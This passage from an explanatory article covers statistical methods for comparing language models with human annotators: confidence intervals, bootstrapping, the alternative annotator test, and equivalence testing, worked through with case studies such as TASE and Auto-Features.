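The formula above gives intervals that are too narrow for small samples. For someone who gets 20 out of 20 right, it gives an interval of zero width. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 items. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, on which the formula relies.) For simple right-or-wrong scores they recommend the Wilson interval, among others:

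[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

The 95% Wilson interval is 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20, and 39% to 78% for the proofreader's recall. For the best astronomer in AstroAlertBench, who got seven out of 15 right, it is 25% to 70%.

F1 isn't an average over items, so neither formula applies to it. Bowyer and colleagues suggest adding one to each of the four counts (true and false positives and negatives) and using the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. They draw thousands of plausible sets of proportions from that distribution, calculate F1 for each set, and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. The proofreader's F1 is 0.55, with an interval of about 0.36 to 0.70.

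All of these intervals assume that the items are independent. Sentences from the same document often aren't, because some documents are harder than others. If the 100 sentences came from five documents and results within a document had a correlation of 0.1, the sample would provide only as much information as about 34 independent sentences.

### Why three people say little about people in general

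Suppose three people each answer 1,000 questions and get 70%, 80% and 90% right. Treating their 3,000 answers as independent gives an average of 80% with a 95% interval of 1.4 points either way. That interval is far too narrow for a claim about people in general, because the researchers sampled only three people. The three scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, so the standard error of their average is 10/√3 = 5.8 points. With so few people, the multiplier is 4.30 instead of 1.96, and the interval is 25 points either way. With the same standard deviation, it would be about 7 points for ten people and about 4 for thirty.

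If *m* people all answer the same *n* items, the variance of their average score is approximately

σ²(people)/*m* + σ²(items)/*n* + σ²(rest)/(*mn*).

The first term reflects differences in ability between people, the second reflects differences in difficulty between items, and the third reflects everything else, such as momentary slips. Adding items doesn't reduce the first term, so the three people in the example would have an interval of about 25 points even if they answered a million questions. The first term matters less if the claim is only that a model beats those three people.

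Repeated runs of a model have the same limitation. Running it ten times on 100 items produces 1,000 answers, but they still cover only 100 items. Researchers can measure how much the runs differ by treating each as an annotator and calculating Krippendorff's alpha, as *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) does. Runs can differ even when the model always chooses its most probable next word. In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) ran a small model three times in this way, and its F1 on about 19,500 items differed by less than 0.1 points. Such differences are negligible compared with the uncertainty from a handful of annotators, but they would probably be larger on a short test or if the model chose its words more randomly.

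### Comparing people and a model on the same items

When people and a model answer the same questions, researchers can compare them question by question. This removes much of the uncertainty about the gap, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores. For example, if a person gets 160 of 200 questions right and a model gets 172, researchers can count the questions that only one of them got right.

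| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 156 | 4 |
| Person wrong | 16 | 24 |

The model's lead is (16 − 4)/200 = 6 points. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of questions that only one of them got right, the standard error of the difference is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n* = √(20 − 144/200)/200 = 2.2 points.

The interval for the lead therefore runs from about 1.7 to 10.3 points. Treating the scores as coming from different questions would give −1.3 to 13.3, which includes zero. If people answered only part of the test, as on BoolQ, where they saw 3% of the items, their score should be compared with the model's score on those same items. Bowyer and colleagues found that the ordinary paired interval is also too narrow when there are few items. Pairing does not reduce the uncertainty about how people in general would score, because this comparison uses only one person's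 score.

A bootstrap imitates repeating a study by drawing new samples from the data already collected. It can account for uncertainty from both items and annotators by resampling both. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) describes this version, which researchers can use to compare people with a model.

1. Draw *n* items at random from the *n* items in the study, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
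2. Draw *m* annotators from the *m* annotators in the same way.
3. Build a new table from the chosen annotators' answers to the chosen items. Anyone drawn twice counts twice.
4. Calculate the human score by the study's usual rule, such as the average or a majority vote.
5. Score the model on the same drawn items and subtract the human score.
6. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

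If the model answered several times, step 5 can also draw one of its runs. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) compares image and video models with people's judgments. It resamples participants and scenes 10,000 times and uses the same draws for every model, which keeps comparisons between models paired. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* resamples only the items, so its intervals apply only to the annotators who took part.

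Even the two-way bootstrap can't make up for having too few people. With three people who score 70%, 80% and 90%, about one in 27 samples (3.7%) contains only the weakest person. If the number of questions is very large, the interval for the human average is therefore 70% to 90%. That is less than half as wide as the interval of 25 points either way, because the bootstrap never draws anyone worse than the weakest participant or better than the strongest.

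The method also works only if everyone answered the same items. When people answered different items, Omar and colleagues resample the items and then the answers within each item. This doesn't require knowing who gave which answer, but the resulting interval can't account for how many people took part.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror designed their test for tasks without trusted reference labels. At least three annotators and the model label the same items, usually 50 to 100.

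1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out. For ratings on a scale, use the distance from the remaining ratings instead.
3. Find the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person (ρ*ᶠ*) and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model (ρ*ʰ*). Ties count towards both.
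4. Test whether ρ*ᶠ* > ρ*ʰ* − ε. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for every annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of annotators against whom the model passed. The model passes overall if this is at least 0.5.

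The test in step 4 is a paired *t*-test. For each item, *d* is 1 if only the person did at least as well as the other, −1 if only the model did, and 0 for a tie. If *d* has a mean of *d̄* and a standard deviation of *s*, then

*t* = (*d̄* − ε)/(*s*/√*n*).

A strongly negative value favours the model. Step 5 uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure to limit the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%. With three annotators, if there is only one win, its p-value must be below 0.009.

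Suppose the person does better on 15 of 100 items, the model on 12, and they tie on the other 73. Then *d̄* is 0.03 and *s* is 0.52. With the allowance for experts, *t* is −3.3 and the p-value is below 0.001, so the model counts as beating this person. With the allowance for crowdworkers, *t* is −1.3 and the p-value is 0.09, so it doesn't. The model did slightly worse than the person here, so a pass means that it is good enough given its lower cost. The allowance often decides the outcome. In Calderon and colleagues' data, nearly all of the four models they examined passed with an allowance above 0.3, and nearly all failed with one below 0.05. Researchers should therefore choose the allowance before they see the results.

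To test whether a model outperforms people, researchers set ε to 0 and compare everyone with trusted labels instead of with one another. The winning rate can then show that a model with a better score than the human average still loses to most of the people. If three people score 80, 80 and 20 on an exam and a model scores 70, the model beats the average of 60 but only one of the three people.

The test assumes that the annotators are competent and that their shared opinion is close to the truth. If they all make the same mistake, the test favours a model that makes it too. Suppose three annotators give identical labels to 100 items, and a shared misconception makes 25 of those labels wrong. A model that labels all 100 correctly loses to each annotator on 25 items and fails even with an allowance of 0.2. A model with the same misconception ties on every item and passes. Calderon and colleagues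 prove that the ideal model for this test always gives the majority's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

A result from Omar and colleagues' related test suggests this isn't always a problem in practice. For one set of images with trusted labels, annotators were right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the annotators passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But people rarely misidentify the objects in such images, so shared mistakes may matter more on harder tasks.

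Weak annotators also make the test easier to pass, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report inter-annotator agreement and, when agreement is low, to use a smaller allowance and more items. In Omar and colleagues' version, the allowance grows with human disagreement, and a model answering at random began to pass once Krippendorff's alpha fell below 0.1. They recommend an alpha of at least 0.2.

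A very common label causes a different problem. In one set of summaries, annotators gave the top rating for consistency 89% of the time, so a model that always gave it would pass. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model passed, although its ratings across all aspects of the summaries correlated with people's at only 0.12. Giving more weight to items with rare labels reduces this problem.

The winning rate is of little use when each person labels only a few items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators each compared ten pairs, too few to show a difference between the model and any one annotator, so the paper used the average of ρ*ᶠ* over all annotators instead. This average is also better for comparing models, because the winning rate rises with the number of items and, with three annotators, can take only four values.

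Trying many models and prompts makes a lucky pass more likely. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the test to models grading student answers on 103 criteria. For 87.4% of the criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt passed, but only 41.9% of all 5,787 attempts did. With about 56 attempts per criterion, some passes were probably lucky, although 41.9% is far too high for luck to explain most of them. The paper describes its best results as an upper bound. Testing the chosen combination on separate items would show how well it performs.

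### When "no significant difference" means "about equal"

A small study can miss a large difference between people and a model. A test that finds no significant difference therefore doesn't show that the two are equally good, though researchers sometimes conclude that it does. If a person gets 18 of 20 questions right and a model gets 14 of 20 different questions right, a *t*-test gives a p-value of about 0.12, despite a gap of 20 percentage points.

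To show that two scores are about equal, researchers first decide how large a difference would matter, called the margin. They then check whether the interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin.

| Claim | Interval for the model's score minus people's |
|---|---|
| The model is better | Entirely above 0 |
| The model is at most slightly worse (non-inferiority) | Entirely above minus the margin |
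| The two are about equal (equivalence) | Entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin |

For the last two claims, researchers usually use a 90% interval, which is the same as testing each limit separately at the 5% level. Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. Suppose people and the model both have a true score of 80% and the margin is 5 points. An 80% chance of showing equivalence requires about 1,100 questions each if they answer different questions. About 340 are enough if they answer the same questions and, on 10% of them, one is right and the other is wrong.

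Omar and colleagues argue that non-inferiority is the right standard for replacing annotators, because a model shouldn't fail the test for being more reliable than people. Equivalence suits studies of how opinions differ, because a model that makes answers more uniform would hide the variation researchers want to measure.

In *TASE*, for example, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) claimed equivalence without such a test. The benchmark covers basic text skills, such as counting letters and reordering words, in Chinese, English and Korean. The team recruited three native speakers of each language and used 200 questions for each type of task. People averaged 89.2%, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged 65.6%.

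Zhao and colleagues ran *t*-tests to justify using 200 questions instead of the full set. They found high p-values and accepted the hypothesis of no difference, but high p-values don't show that the sample gives nearly the same result as the full set. The appendix says the tests compared people's scores on the sample with top models' scores on the full set, but finding no difference there would contradict the 24-point gap between them. Other passages suggest that the tests compared scores on the sample with scores on the full set, which would make more sense but still wouldn't show how precise the human scores are.

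An ordinary confidence interval would have shown whether the sample of questions was large enough. For a task on which people score 89%, drawing 200 questions at random makes the score uncertain by at most about 4 points either way. The small number of people is a bigger concern. But if speakers' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of the nine would be uncertain by about 8 points, a third of the overall gap, so people almost certainly did better overall than the models of 2025.

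Smaller gaps on single tasks are less certain. On riddles about the form of words, o3 scored 52% and people 46%. The choice of 200 questions could account for up to 7 points either way, and people probably differ a lot in their skill at riddles.

### The limited claim in Auto-Features

Ventirozos and colleagues had the opposite imbalance, with many annotators but few items that two people had labelled. Their annotators matched phrases in British car adverts, such as "alloys", to features in the manufacturer's catalogue, choosing from about 16 options. Before letting Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash do this alone, the researchers compared its agreement with people to people's agreement with one another.

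| | Tasks | Cohen's kappa (95% interval) | Krippendorff's alpha (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 108 | 0.641 (0.549–0.725) | 0.556 (0.463–0.642) |
| A person and the model | 1,301 | 0.682 (0.653–0.708) | 0.679 (0.653–0.706) |

The intervals for two people are about three times as wide, which is roughly what we would expect from a twelfth as many tasks. The kappa intervals overlap but the alpha intervals don't, so the model seems to agree with people better than people agree with one another. But Ventirozos and colleagues claim only that the model is as reliable as an additional annotator, because the two rows come from different tasks.

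This caution is justified because agreement depended heavily on the type of task. When the person had chosen one feature or none, the model matched that choice exactly in at least 74% of cases. This fell to 34% with two or three features and 14% with four or more. Tasks with two or more features made up 22% of the 1,301. If they made up half of the 108, the model's exact agreement on a similar mix would be between about 48% and 55%, instead of 67%. Two people agreed exactly in 52.5% of cases, so a different mix of tasks could explain the whole difference.

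The researchers had also tuned the model's instructions on the same 1,301 tasks, which probably raised its agreement a little. The final instructions improved its F1 against the human labels from 0.679 to 0.702.

If the tasks were comparable, the data would support the limited claim that the model is non-inferior to people with a margin of 0.1, because its kappa would be 0.04 higher than theirs, with an interval from about −0.05 to 0.13. A paired comparison would not need to assume that the tasks are comparable. The model later labelled all 5,440 tasks in the project, presumably including the 108 that two people had done, so comparing its answers with theirs on those 108 would probably need no new annotation.
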